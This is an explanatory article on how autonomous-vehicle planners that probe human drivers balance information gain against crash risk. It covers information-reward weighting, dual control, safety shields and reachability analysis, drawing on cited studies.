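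Following distance complicates the interpretation too. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of experiments in which the average response time to a braking car ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Differences in the time gap between the cars explained 88% of that variation. In the texting experiment, each extra second of following distance added about half a second to the reaction time, several times the effect of texting. A planner that interprets late braking as distraction without correcting for the gap could mistake a careful driver who stays well back for an inattentive one.

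### When the conflict is weaker

An autonomous car can learn some useful things about a driver without a close encounter. In the simulation by Wang, Lyu and Dolan, for example, the car could learn how fast a driver wanted to travel from behaviour that had little to do with avoiding a crash.

Even when the car is testing reaction time, it may not need to wait for the full 12-metre difference. In the braking example, the attentive driver starts braking after one second. Half a second later, that driver has slowed by 2 m/s and the distracted driver has not slowed at all. If the front car's sensors can detect this difference, it can end the test then and accelerate back to 20 m/s at 2 m/s². If the follower never brakes, the gap shrinks by 8.4 metres over the whole manoeuvre. If the front car instead slowed to 14 m/s and stayed there, the same follower would close a 20-metre gap and hit it after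 about 4.3 seconds.

Ending the test early makes it safer but the result less reliable. In Gao's recordings, half of the people driving normally had not braked after 1.3 seconds, so a decision at 1.5 seconds would label many of them distracted. That mistake may only make the car more cautious. But if a distracted driver happens to glance up and brake promptly, the car could judge them attentive and rely on them just as they look away again. Retreating also requires clear road ahead.

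Testing from farther away also reduces the danger. If the 6 m/s test starts at 60 metres, even the three-second driver still has a gap of 43.5 metres. But at the same closing speed, the angle that the front car fills in the follower's view grows only one-ninth as fast at 60 metres as at 20. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that closely reproduces how people brake and swerve in several emergencies. The modelled driver cannot perceive small differences in speed at long range, and so may be late to recognise even abrupt braking.

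The modelled driver also expects other vehicles to follow the rules, for example by staying in their lanes, until there is enough evidence that they won't. Even an attentive driver might therefore not react to a slight drift towards the line. Small or distant tests carry little risk, but a car should not infer much from a driver's failure to respond to them.

A modest risk now may still prevent a larger one later. Suppose the front car will soon have to slow from 20 to 8 m/s for a queue, and the driver 20 metres behind takes three seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s², the follower loses 30 metres and hits it. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the follower loses only 6 metres, because they start braking while the front car is still near its original speed. Braking gently takes about 110 metres more road, so the front car benefits from learning early how the driver reacts.

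A car that could always brake gently would not need to test drivers for this purpose, but waiting in traffic can also create risks. Gadginmath and colleagues report that their probing planner had better safety results than other planners in simulated merges and dense intersections. This is evidence that probing can reduce danger overall, although the drivers in those tests were computer models.

### Passengers and third vehicles

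When a braking test goes wrong, the self-driving car is the one that gets hit. In *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions*, Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas between 2023 and 2025. Police recorded an injury for 21.3% of drivers in the struck vehicles and 12.8% of those in the striking vehicles. About a third of the struck vehicles also carried passengers. Most of the injuries were minor, but seven of the struck drivers died or had suspected serious injuries. These were ordinary police-recorded crashes, so they don't show how often a failed braking test would hurt someone, but they indicate that people in the front car face a greater risk of injury.

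Nudging into another lane might shift more of the risk to the human driver being tested. In the same study's 1,216 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 12.5% of struck drivers had a recorded injury, compared with 8.1% of striking drivers. The researchers defined the striking vehicle as the one at fault, which would often be the self-driving car if it had crossed the line.

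Other drivers can be in danger even if the two cars never touch. According to a National Academies report on freeway rear-end crashes, when a following driver brakes harder than the car in front, the next driver has less distance to stop, and a crash becomes harder to avoid for each driver further back.

In the braking example, with a 15-metre starting gap, the three-second driver can avoid the front car only by braking at 6 m/s² or more, at least twice the rate the front car used. If a third driver behind them then reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², their gap to the car ahead shrinks by 7.5 metres, compared with 4.5 metres if they had been directly behind the front car. If the third driver also takes three seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 19.5 metres. The front car's belief about the second driver gives it no information about the third, whom its sensors may not even be able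 to detect.

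## How is information weighed against the risk of a crash?

The 2016 planner adds the two together. Each time it plans, it looks for the manoeuvre with the highest total of

information gain + λ × task reward.

The number λ (lambda) is the amount of information, in nats, that the planner treats as equal to one point of task reward. Sadigh and colleagues kept the task reward in the sum "as a measure of safety", so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it probed the driver. They chose λ by experiment, though they noted that other techniques could adjust it over time.

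In their tests, the task reward was a simple function for avoiding collisions. They give no formula for it, but their driver models handle collision avoidance with Gaussians, smooth bumps centred on the other cars that fade with distance. Whatever its exact shape, the car's own term is a soft penalty, so the car can still choose a plan that passes very close to another car if that plan is informative enough.

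The value of λ also doesn't affect the balance between safety and the car's other goals. If the task reward covered both progress and collisions, a larger λ would make the car probe less, but it would increase the weight on both by the same proportion, so the car would be just as likely to cut in to save time.

Later planners kept the same basic design. Wang, Lyu and Dolan added a safety reward to their 2023 probing objective and again chose its weight by trial. In their 2025 planner, Gadginmath and colleagues weighted utility (following the intended route smoothly) and safety at 0.9 each, and information at 0.1.

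The nine-to-one weighting of safety over information doesn't by itself show how much danger the planner will accept for a given amount of information, because the two weights multiply quantities on different scales. Ideally, the 2025 planner would be required to keep a minimum distance from every predicted path, but that requirement was too hard to compute with, so the planner uses a smooth penalty instead. Under the published settings, the penalty for any one predicted position at any one time step lies between 0 and about 0.78. After weighting, driving straight through that position instead of staying far away adds a penalty of at most 0.70, which seven nats of information would offset. An overlap that lasts several time steps adds more.

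### How much crash risk can a probe carry?

For a planner of the 2016 type, the exchange is easy to work out. Suppose a probe yields an expected information gain of G nats and raises the probability of a crash by p, and a crash costs C points of task reward. If the probe has no other effect on the task reward, it changes the plan's score by G − λpC. The planner prefers probing to staying put whenever

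p < G / (λC).

The right-hand side is the break-even crash probability, and λC is the penalty for a crash, expressed in nats. With two driver types, G cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most uncertainty there can be about the driver's type. The nudge in the earlier example had an expected gain of 0.28 nats.

| Cost of a crash, λC | Highest risk accepted for 0.69 nats | Highest risk accepted for 0.28 nats |
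|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nats | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 100,000 nats | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 7 million nats | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 25 million |

A penalty of 1,000 nats per crash still allows one crash in every 1,440 probes, even though no probe can yield as much as one nat of information.

The table gives crashes per probe, whereas road statistics give crashes per distance, so any comparison with human driving depends on how often the car probes. As a rough guide, police in the United States record about six million crashes a year over some 5.2 trillion kilometres of driving, or one for every 850,000 km. At a λC of 1,000, a car that probed once per kilometre, always at the highest risk it would accept, would crash every 1,440 km, about 590 times the human rate. Crashes from probing alone would match the human rate at a λC of about 590,000 and equal about a twelfth of it at 7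 million. Probing ten times per kilometre would make the crash rate from probing ten times higher.

These are upper limits, since most probes would carry less risk than the planner allows. They also give all crashes the same weight, although deaths are far rarer than police-recorded crashes and a designer would want to give them much more weight.

At this level of risk, a designer can't reliably choose λ by experiment. After 500 simulated encounters without a crash, the designer can only be 95% confident that the crash rate is below about 1 in 170. Confirming with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million encounters without a crash. Two values of λ could look equally safe in a simulator but have crash rates on the road that differ by a factor of thousands.

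### Why a limit on information matters

The calculation above works only because the information gain from a probe has an upper limit. Without one, no finite crash penalty could guarantee that the accepted risk stays below a chosen level. A designer who knows the limit can choose a penalty that keeps the risk below any level they want.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan explain that they can add a safety term to their objective because their measure of information, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is bounded. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many driver types the planner considers. This limit applies to the whole plan because the objective adds up the changes in divergence at each step, and these cancel to leave only the divergence between the starting belief and the final one.

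Gadginmath and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each state's old probability to its new one, then averages the logarithms, weighted by the old probabilities. The ratio becomes very large when a state that had a substantial probability is left with almost none. The table compares the measures for a car that starts with a fifty-fifty belief and becomes nearly certain after seeing a reaction.

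| New probability of the likelier type | Fall in entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.64 nats | 0.19 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 99.99% | 0.69 nats | 0.22 nats | 3.91 nats |
| 99.999999% | 0.69 nats | 0.22 nats | 8.52 nats |

Raising the car's confidence about a driver from 99.99% to 99.999999% hardly affects its driving decisions, but it more than doubles the Kullback-Leibler reward. A car using that measure could therefore keep being rewarded for probing a driver it already understood. The 2025 planner does have a separate cutoff that removes the reward for information when it estimates that the risk is high.

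Entropy also has a maximum, but it rises with the number of driver types and is ln n for n equally likely types. A planner that considered 30 types, as Wang, Lyu and Dolan's does, could gain a reward of up to 3.4 nats by reducing entropy. With λC at 1,000, it would accept a crash risk of 1 in 290 for a probe that fully revealed the driver's type, nearly five times the risk it would accept with two types. An engineer who split two broad types into 30 finer ones would unintentionally make the car accept more risk, unless they also raised λ.

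### Why a higher penalty also rules out harmless probes

A planner that uses smooth bumps penalizes the car for being near another vehicle, whether or not a crash is likely, so making λC very large does not solve the problem. That would work if the planner instead multiplied an accurate crash probability by the penalty for a crash.

Suppose two cars are side by side with their centres d metres apart, and the penalty is

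M × exp(−d²/2),

where M is the height of the bump after multiplying by λ. Both cars are two metres wide, so they touch when d is 2. In neighbouring lanes their centres are normally about 3.5 metres apart. The formula and figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any bump of this kind.

| Height of the bump, M | Closest distance that 0.69 nats can justify | Penalty for driving alongside at 3.5 m |
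|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 2.3 m | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000 nats | 3.8 m | 2.2 nats |
| 7 million nats | 5.7 m | 15,000 nats |

With a penalty height of 10, a fully revealing probe can bring the cars within 30 centimetres of touching. At 1,000, the planner rejects every drift towards the neighbouring car, and the penalty for driving alongside it, even in the planner's own lane, is larger than the reward for any probe. At 7 million, avoiding a car alongside outweighs almost everything else. This is the frozen robot problem again, this time caused by the penalty.

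Intermediate heights don't solve the problem, because the same smooth curve sets the penalty for both a harmless drift and a collision. A curve low enough to allow the drift makes the penalty for a collision much too small. For the car to drift half a metre towards its neighbour, leaving a metre between them, the height has to be about 62, which makes the penalty for touching only about 8 nats. A planner that averaged the penalty over its predictions would then accept roughly a one-in-12 chance of contact in exchange for 0.69 nats of information.

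A designer can make the bump narrower and steeper, so that the penalty stays close to zero until the cars are almost touching. The penalty then behaves more like a hard constraint but is harder to optimise. The 2016 planner improves its plan by following slopes, and this penalty would have almost no slope until the cars were nearly touching, where it would suddenly become very steep.

### When the belief is wrong

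Even a perfectly shaped penalty depends on an estimate of how likely a crash is, and the planner derives that estimate from the belief that the probe is supposed to correct. With two driver types, the estimate is

p = P(attentive) × crash risk if attentive + P(distracted) × crash risk if distracted.

Suppose that pulling in front of a distracted driver causes a crash one time in 100, that pulling in front of an attentive driver never does, and that the driver is in fact distracted.

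| Planner's probability of "distracted" | Crash risk the planner calculates | Actual crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 18% | 1 in 550 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the manoeuvre would barely pass a test that allows a crash risk of one in ten million, although its actual risk is 100,000 times higher. Increasing λ can't correct this, because λ multiplies the mistaken estimate. If the planner gives "distracted" a probability of zero, no finite penalty has any effect, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

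A planner can easily become extremely confident about the driver's state. With the reaction rates from the earlier example, each time the driver brakes, the odds in favour of "attentive" rise by a factor of 4.5. Eight observations of braking lower the probability of "distracted" from 50% to below 0.001%. A planner that updates its belief ten times a second, and treats each moment of braking as new evidence, could reach that level in less than a second, even though the driver braked only once and may have done so for some other reason.

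If the belief is well calibrated, the estimates are right on average. Among drivers that the planner considers 1% likely to be distracted, one in 100 is, and the expected cost already includes the occasional bad surprise. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu must assume this calibration in their 2026 analysis of the cost of probing. On a real road, calibration depends on the driver models. In the earlier example, the planner misjudged how often distracted drivers brake and put the chance of distraction at 18% instead of 40%, so it would understate the crash risk by more than half. Drivers who fit none of the planner's types cause a different error, because the planner has ruled them out before the encounter begins. Gadginmath and colleagues, for instance, assume that other drivers never set out to cause a collision or disruption.

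Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu are most concerned about very uncertain cars. They argue that such a car cannot reliably estimate its own risk, yet existing methods set its safety threshold as if the car were nearly certain. The table suggests that confident mistakes are more dangerous. A car with a fifty-fifty belief underestimates the risk from a distracted driver by only half, while a car that has drawn the wrong conclusion from a probe can be wrong by orders of magnitude. In both cases, a planner can't use its own belief to check whether that belief is safe to act on.

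### Valuing information by the decisions it improves

Another objection to the 2016 formula is that it rewards information even when the car has no use for it. A nat measures only how much uncertainty has been removed, not whether the car will drive better as a result.

Suppose completing a merge earns one point, waiting for another gap earns nothing, and a crash loses 1,000 points. Suppose also that merging in front of a distracted driver causes a crash one time in 100. Crashes then lose 10 points per merge on average, for a net score of −9. Merging in front of an attentive driver earns the one point. The car should therefore merge only if the driver is more than 90% likely to be attentive.

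The car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, so for now it should wait. If it nudges once and the driver brakes, that probability rises to 82%, which is still too low for the car to stop waiting. If the driver doesn't brake, it falls to 11%. The nudge has an expected information gain of 0.28 nats, but on its own it has no value because the car would wait whether or not the driver braked.

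If the car nudges twice, the driver brakes both times in 42.5% of cases. In those cases, the probability of "attentive" rises to 95%, and merging is worth about 0.53 points on average. Averaged over all possible reactions, nudging twice and then deciding whether to merge is worth 0.225 points, before subtracting the points lost by nudging. This is the value of information, the increase in expected reward from choosing after seeing the reactions. The car should nudge twice if doing so loses fewer than 0.225 points.

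A planner that works this way at every step is Bayes-optimal, meaning it gets the highest expected reward possible given its starting belief and its models of drivers. It has no λ, because it measures everything in task reward. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) point out in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* that it can also ignore a driver who makes no difference to its plans. A planner rewarded for information, however, can gain reward by probing anyone nearby.

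Control engineers have studied the same idea since 1960 under the name dual control, so called because one action can both move a system towards its goal and reveal how the system works. Hu and Fisac (2022) explain in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* that, in driving, an optimal dual controller tests people's reactions only to the extent that doing so improves the car's expected performance.

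In the language of POMDPs, the best achievable value V depends on both the physical situation x and the belief b:

V(x, b) = max over actions of [reward now + expected V(x′, b′)],

where x′ and b′ are the situation and the belief after the driver has reacted. A probe may lower the reward now, but it earns this back if b′ allows better decisions later. The formula needs no separate term for information, since the future value already includes it.

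### Why the ideal planner is out of reach

In the merge example, a planner that looked only one nudge ahead would assign no value to nudging, because it must also consider the second nudge to find any value in the first. In general, a planner has to consider every action, every reaction to it, the belief that results, the best next action under that belief, and so on. With ten possible manoeuvres, five possible reactions and ten time steps, there are about 10¹⁷ sequences. The real problem is harder still, because cars and drivers can steer and accelerate by any amount, and a belief can take any value between 0 and 1.

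Hu and Fisac explain that the planner has to optimise the car's actions while averaging over human behaviour, with each calculation nested inside the other. Dividing the range of beliefs into a grid makes the problem finite, but the computation then grows exponentially. They sort the available shortcuts into explicit and implicit dual control.

Explicit methods plan in a simpler way and add an artificial reward for probing. Hu and Fisac place the approach of Sadigh and colleagues in this group. They observe that designing the reward and tuning its weight can be difficult and may give inconsistent results. (In their own notation λ multiplies the information, so a larger λ there means more probing, the reverse of the 2016 formula.)

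Chen and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this shortcut. Their planner treats its current belief as fixed while it plans, but adds a bonus for actions expected to change that belief. They prove that if the bonus has a large enough weight, the planner performs close to Bayes-optimally in all but a limited number of time steps.

The proof offers limited reassurance for driving. The required weight grows with the square of the number of situations the car can be in. With 1,000 situations, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95 (a common setting for how much later rewards count), the expression for it comes to more than a billion. The guarantee also leaves out a limited number of steps, and a single bad step can cause a crash.

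Chen and colleagues added guidance from a person because their planner might probe too aggressively. An experimenter drove the robot's car carefully in a simulator while ten volunteers drove the other car, each playing an aggressive driver in half the runs and a conservative one in the rest. From these 160 interactions, the planner learned how likely a careful driver would be to take each action in each situation, and it scaled down the bonus for unlikely actions. In simulated driving, probing made the car more efficient, and adding the guidance also made it safer. The guidance discourages dangerous probes but does not rule them out. The proof requires every action to have a probability above zero, so the bonus for a dangerous probe never disappears entirely, and the guidance does not change the task reward, which might favour the same action.

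### Approximating the value of information directly

Implicit methods keep the Bayes-optimal formula and approximate the calculation. Hu and Fisac do this with a scenario tree, in which each branch is a sampled possibility for the driver's hidden state and next reaction. The planner samples only a small number of these. It updates its belief about the driver and chooses controls separately on each branch, so the plan can include "merge if the driver brakes, otherwise stay back". The probabilities and predicted positions on the branches depend on the car's actions, so the planner can account for what a nudge would reveal about the driver that waiting would not.

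The tree grows exponentially, so it has to stop branching early. In one illustration, the tree branches for two steps and then continues for four more without further learning. The planner can therefore miss the value of a long series of probes, just as one that looked only one step ahead would miss the value of two nudges.

Hu and Fisac compared their implicit planner with an explicit version, which received a tuned reward for information, and with three planners that did not probe. They ran each design 100 times in a simulated overtaking scenario, at several caution settings. Both probing planners balanced safety and performance better than the others. The explicit version also kept its collision rate low, but it consistently performed worse on the driving task than the implicit one. In one run, it quickly reduced its uncertainty about the human driver but then did not find the more efficient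 option of overtaking on the right.

The implicit and explicit versions each took about half a second per decision with one human driver nearby and about four seconds with three people. Both times are longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time step. The simulated humans came from the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planners used to predict them.

A comparison by Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu gives some independent support. They rebuilt Hu and Fisac's implicit planner and an explicit planner based on the work of Sadigh and colleagues, then ran each through 500 simulated merges and 500 intersections without signals.

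| Planner | Collisions, merge | Collisions, intersection | Information gain, merge | Information gain, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit (Hu and Fisac) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.12 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Explicit (Sadigh and colleagues) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.19 nats | 0.15 nats |

The implicit planner learned less about the other driver and crashed about half as often, with 16 crashes in total against 31. This fits the idea that the usefulness of information matters more than the amount. But Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu say the implicit planner also allows for a safety filter that can override it, and if the tests used one, it could explain part of the difference. Their own planner, which explicitly rewards gathering information and adjusts its safety margin to its confidence, gathered the most information and had the fewest collisions. A separate reward for information can evidently work well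 if the rest of the planner limits its influence.

### What a finite price still allows

Even a Bayes-optimal planner would accept some risk of a crash. In the merge example, a driver who has braked twice still has about a 5% chance of being distracted, so merging leads to a crash about once in 2,100 attempts. The planner merges anyway, because the expected loss from crashes is 0.47 points and completing the merge gains one point. It would also accept a crash risk of up to 1 in 4,400 from the pair of nudges, because at that risk the expected loss equals the nudges' value of 0.225 points.

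Accepting some risk can be reasonable, since every car journey carries a small chance of a crash. The Bayes-optimal approach expresses the choice in terms that people can debate, such as how much danger to accept to avoid a given delay. There is no obvious way to decide how much risk of injury a nat, a unit of information, justifies.

Choosing the penalty for a crash is still difficult. If the penalty is ten million points instead of 1,000, the car in the example may merge only when the driver is more than 99.999% likely to be attentive. That would take eight braking responses in a row, so in practice the car would wait. If the penalty is infinite, every plan with any chance of a crash, including staying in lane, is infinitely bad, and the planner cannot choose between them.

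Like the 2016 planner, the Bayes-optimal planner depends on the accuracy of its belief. It makes the best possible decisions if its driver models and starting belief are right. Otherwise, it can assign high probability to a wrong conclusion about the driver.

Hu and Fisac's ideal version of the problem includes a condition, separate from the reward, that the car must never enter a failure state, such as a collision. For their simulations, they relaxed that condition into a soft penalty, which is easier to compute with and always leaves the planner with some plan to follow. As a result, they can no longer guarantee that the car will stay out of the failure states. They report only that their planner's collision rate stayed below 15%, even at its least cautious setting.

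## How can collision avoidance be made a condition instead of a cost?

A designer can keep the safety condition, which Hu and Fisac relaxed into a penalty, and let the planner choose among the plans that meet it. The planner first discards every plan that could leave the car without an escape if the other driver took some action within stated physical limits. It then chooses the best remaining plan, for instance the one with the highest sum of information gain and weighted task reward, as in the 2016 planner. The weight on task reward, λ, still sets how much progress the car gives up to learn about a driver, but changing λ cannot bring back a discarded plan.

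The safety condition also doesn't depend on the planner's belief about the driver, so a planner with a confident but wrong estimate that the driver behind is attentive has to leave as much room as one with no information about that driver. Instead, the designer has to specify the assumed limits on how late a driver could react, how hard they could accelerate and how sharply they could turn.

### A limit on the braking test

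The braking test shows how much information such a condition gives up. Two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the front car slows by D at 3 m/s² and then holds its new speed. Suppose the designer requires a gap of at least 5 metres throughout, and assumes that any driver behind will react within three seconds and then brake at 4 m/s². The slowest permitted driver may then use up at most 15 metres of the gap:

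3D + D²/8 − D²/6 ≤ 15.

The largest slowdown that satisfies this condition is about 5.4 m/s. It leaves the three-second driver 5 metres behind the front car and a one-second driver 15.8 metres behind, a signal of 10.8 metres. The 6 m/s test had a signal of 12 metres but left the slow driver only 3.5 metres behind. In this case, the condition reduces the signal by a tenth.

It removes much more when the cars start closer together.

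| Starting gap | Largest permitted slowdown | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.7 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 15 m | 3.5 m/s | 7.0 m |
| 20 m | 5.4 m/s | 10.8 m |
| 30 m | 9.6 m/s | 19.2 m |

When the driver is 5 metres behind, the car is not allowed to test them at all. The limit also depends on the driver's approach speed. If a driver 20 metres behind is travelling at 22 m/s instead of 20, the largest permitted slowdown falls from 5.4 to 2.5 m/s.

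### Keeping an escape open

The 5.4 m/s limit assumes that the front car sticks to its plan whatever happens. A real car can monitor the gap and speed up again if the driver behind doesn't brake. Suppose it can accelerate at 2 m/s² on a clear road, and the driver behind may do anything except accelerate. If that driver is closing at d metres per second, the front car can match their speed before the gap has shrunk by more than d²/4 metres. It can therefore always keep 5 metres clear as long as

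gap ≥ 5 + d²/4.

This requirement is stricter than not having crashed yet. Two cars 6 metres apart and closing at 10 m/s have not collided, but the front car would need 25 metres to get away, so only the driver behind can prevent a crash.

A car that meets the condition can keep meeting it indefinitely by accelerating in time. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) calls a set of situations with this property a robust controlled-invariant set. From anywhere inside the set, the car can stay inside forever, whichever available action the other driver takes. If the set also contains no collisions, it is a safe set.

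A shield is a supervisor that keeps the car in the safe set. At each time step, the planner proposes an action, and the shield checks whether any permitted action by the other driver could put the car outside the set one step later. If none could, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action that keeps the car inside. Hu and colleagues show that this works with any planner, so a planner that seeks information needs no safety features of its own.

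In the braking example, the shield lets the planner brake for two seconds if the driver behind keeps a steady speed. By then the front car has slowed by 6 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 14 metres, which equals the limit of 5 + 6²/4, so the shield makes the car accelerate. The car completes the full 6 m/s slowdown and would keep its 5 metres even if the driver never braked. But after two seconds, an attentive driver is only 2 metres farther back than a distracted one, instead of 12, so the car would have to judge the reaction mainly from speed, as in the test that ended early.

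### Computing the safe set

For two cars in one lane, a line of algebra is enough to find the safe set. When both cars can steer, engineers often use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the encounter as a game. The self-driving car tries to stay clear and the other driver tries to hit it. Each situation x gets a value

V(x) = max over the car's responses, min over the driver's actions, of the smallest future distance between the cars.

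If V is positive, the car can stay clear of even a hostile driver; otherwise, such a driver can force a collision. In the braking example, V is the gap minus d²/4, and the condition is that V is at least 5.

The calculation runs backwards in time. It starts with the situations in which the cars already overlap, adds those from which the driver could force an overlap a moment later, and then keeps adding situations from which the driver could force one already included. It lets the car respond at every step, so it is less restrictive than a forward calculation, which finds everywhere the driver could go and forbids the car from being there. The fixed braking plan has the same weakness as the forward calculation because it doesn't let the front car respond.

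Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every combination of positions, angles and speeds. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, described two cars with seven numbers and divided the possibilities into a coarse grid of about ten million points. The calculation took 16 hours, but it only has to be done once because the car can store the values and look them up while driving. Adding two more numbers at the same resolution would make the grid 81 times larger.

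### A full-size car and a reckless driver

Leung and colleagues put such a condition on a real car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as when one car joins a highway while another leaves it. A planner chose the route about three times a second, weighing safety against other goals. The group had modified it to seek information more actively. A lower-level controller, running 100 times a second, steered the car along the route.

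Earlier systems usually switched to the most extreme avoidance manoeuvre when danger was near. Leung and colleagues noticed that many other actions are often still safe at that point. When V fell below a small buffer, their controller ruled out the actions that could let V fall further and chose the remaining action closest to the plan. They wanted the autonomous car to be able to nudge towards another car to signal its intention, as far as that was safe.

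They tested this on a full-size experimental car at about 8 m/s. The other car was virtual, and a person with a joystick steered it carelessly into the real car's path. The new controller swerved and braked only as much as it needed. In simulated comparisons on the same routes, a controller without the safety condition didn't react to the intrusion, and one that switched to full avoidance swerved far out of its lane. In another test, at about 4 m/s, the real car used its own laser sensors to track a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. No test involved a second full-size car.

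The car avoided the collisions, but the guarantee did not strictly hold. V dipped below zero in all the experiments and simulations, so a driver determined to crash could have caused a collision. The reachability calculation had assumed that the car could turn its wheels instantly, but going from full left to full right took about a second. V could fall from 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, too fast for the steering to respond in time.

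A larger buffer would not have solved this, because two cars driving normally side by side already had a V of about 0.5. With a buffer above that, the controller would have pushed the car out of its lane from the start and could not have completed the swap even with a considerate driver. Leung and colleagues instead recommend a more accurate model of the steering, which would add more numbers to a calculation that is already close to its limit.

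### Why a planner should foresee its shield

A shield can keep a bad plan from causing a crash, but it doesn't improve the plan. Suppose a car plans to nudge towards a neighbour, watch the reaction and merge, but the shield cuts the nudge short with hard braking. The car loses time, its passengers get a jolt, and the drivers behind have to respond to sudden braking they can see no reason for. The test may also fail, because the neighbour is now reacting to an emergency manoeuvre instead of the nudge, which the planner chose to get an informative response.

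A planner that ignores its shield will keep choosing plans that the shield will not let it finish. Hu and colleagues designed SHARP to avoid this problem. When SHARP simulates a possible future, it checks whether the shield would intervene. If so, it replaces the planned action with the shield's and counts the resulting loss of speed or comfort. Plans that are likely to end in an emergency manoeuvre therefore score badly before the car starts them.

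The group tested SHARP in simulated highway overtaking and at a simulated intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in each. All the planners had the same shield, so the comparison measured efficiency. SHARP reduced the average driving cost, a score that penalises poor progress and harsh control, by at least 16% compared with a leading planner that did not anticipate the shield, and it triggered the shield less often. In one overtaking run, it followed the human driver in the left lane until that driver moved right, then passed without the shield intervening.

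Another planner had a tuned soft penalty for coming close to the human's car. It did worse than SHARP on both measures. The penalty discouraged the planner from getting close even when doing so would never have triggered the shield, and this interfered with ordinary driving.

These tests provide little evidence about probing, because a recorded driver cannot react to the self-driving car. SHARP also predicts people's movements as if they ignored the car, so it cannot plan a manoeuvre to see how they react. SHARP kept its advantage in 50 more overtaking trials with a simulated driver who did respond, but it treated the responses as unexplained deviations from its predictions.

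### Learning and safety in one planner

The implicit dual-control planner that Hu and Fisac built a year later does predict reactions. Hu and Fisac describe three ways of making it safe:

- A shield like SHARP's gives a worst-case guarantee. It depends only on which situations count as failures and on what the car and the human can physically do, so an error in the driver model doesn't affect it. It does require a bound on disturbances such as wind, which their planner represents with a bell curve that has no upper limit.
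- A chance constraint caps the probability of a collision at a chosen level. The planner has to calculate that probability from its belief, so a wrong belief can still let a dangerous plan through.
- A soft constraint is the penalty that they used in their tests.

Even with soft constraints, active learning led to considerably fewer collisions than the planners that didn't probe. In one overtaking run, the probing car approached the simulated human driver's car along the middle of the road, which revealed the driver's preferred lane and left space on both sides. Six seconds in, the driver's preference changed. The probing car turned sharply and avoided a crash, while all three planners that didn't probe collided.

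A car that learns about drivers early may need its safety condition less often. This is a reason to combine probing with a shield, though probing can't replace one. Hu and Fisac leave the formal guarantee for their dual-control planner to future work.

### Counting on the other driver to help

Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* that a shield treating every driver as truly hostile would have to keep the car an enormous distance from other vehicles. They instead assume that people may drive however they like until safety is at stake, and will then take at least one of a small set of sensible actions, such as braking.

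They call this guarantee safety "modulo fault", meaning that it covers every driver who behaves as assumed and no one else. The term does not assign blame, and the designer is still responsible for choosing reasonable assumptions. For example, the fixed braking plan with its 5.4 m/s limit relies on the driver behind to brake after three seconds, while the plan that speeds up again does not rely on the driver to brake.

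Before each action, their shield checks whether both cars could still stop without touching if the self-driving car braked gently and the human responded in any of the assumed ways. The experiments assumed that the human would brake at least half as hard as the self-driving car while steering up to 18 degrees either way. If the check fails, the self-driving car brakes. The designer can replace stopping on the spot with a response that suits the road. One version pulled over to the side of a highway, and another cleared an intersection before braking, so it never blocked the crossing and took only slightly longer.

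Inala and colleagues put the shield on a deliberately reckless controller that drove straight for its goal and ignored everyone else. In merges, crossings and unprotected left turns, they compared it with a planner they had designed by hand to avoid collisions. In 100 simulations, the shielded car never collided with the simulated humans and was much faster than the hand-designed planner, which had some collisions.

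Then 18 people drove the human car with a keyboard. The shielded car was still faster, but it was no longer always safe, and it had somewhat more unsafe runs than the hand-designed planner. The researchers had made the shield as aggressive as possible without the car hitting the simulated humans, and they had asked participants to try to reach their goals first but to put safety ahead of winning. The mathematics was the same in both experiments, but the real drivers didn't always behave according to the shield's assumptions. The researchers suggest more conservative settings based on data from real drivers.

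### Where the guarantee ends

Small errors in the limits can cause a crash. In the fixed braking plan, a driver who takes four seconds to react instead of three uses up the whole 20 metres and hits the front car at about 1.8 m/s, despite the 5-metre margin. A designer could assume four seconds, which would reduce the permitted slowdown from 5.4 to 3.9 m/s, but no assumed reaction time is certain to cover every driver.

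Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the car measures the follower's speed as 20 m/s when the true speed is 22, it will permit a 5.4 m/s slowdown that needs more than 24 metres, and the three-second driver will hit the car. SHARP assumes that the car can measure positions and past actions accurately, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. A designer can include a bound on sensor errors in the condition, but this requires a larger margin.

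The limits must also describe the self-driving car correctly, as Leung's steering problem showed. In their review of the field, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a shield is only as reliable as its model. If neither the planner nor the shield accounts for an icy road, both can fail at once.

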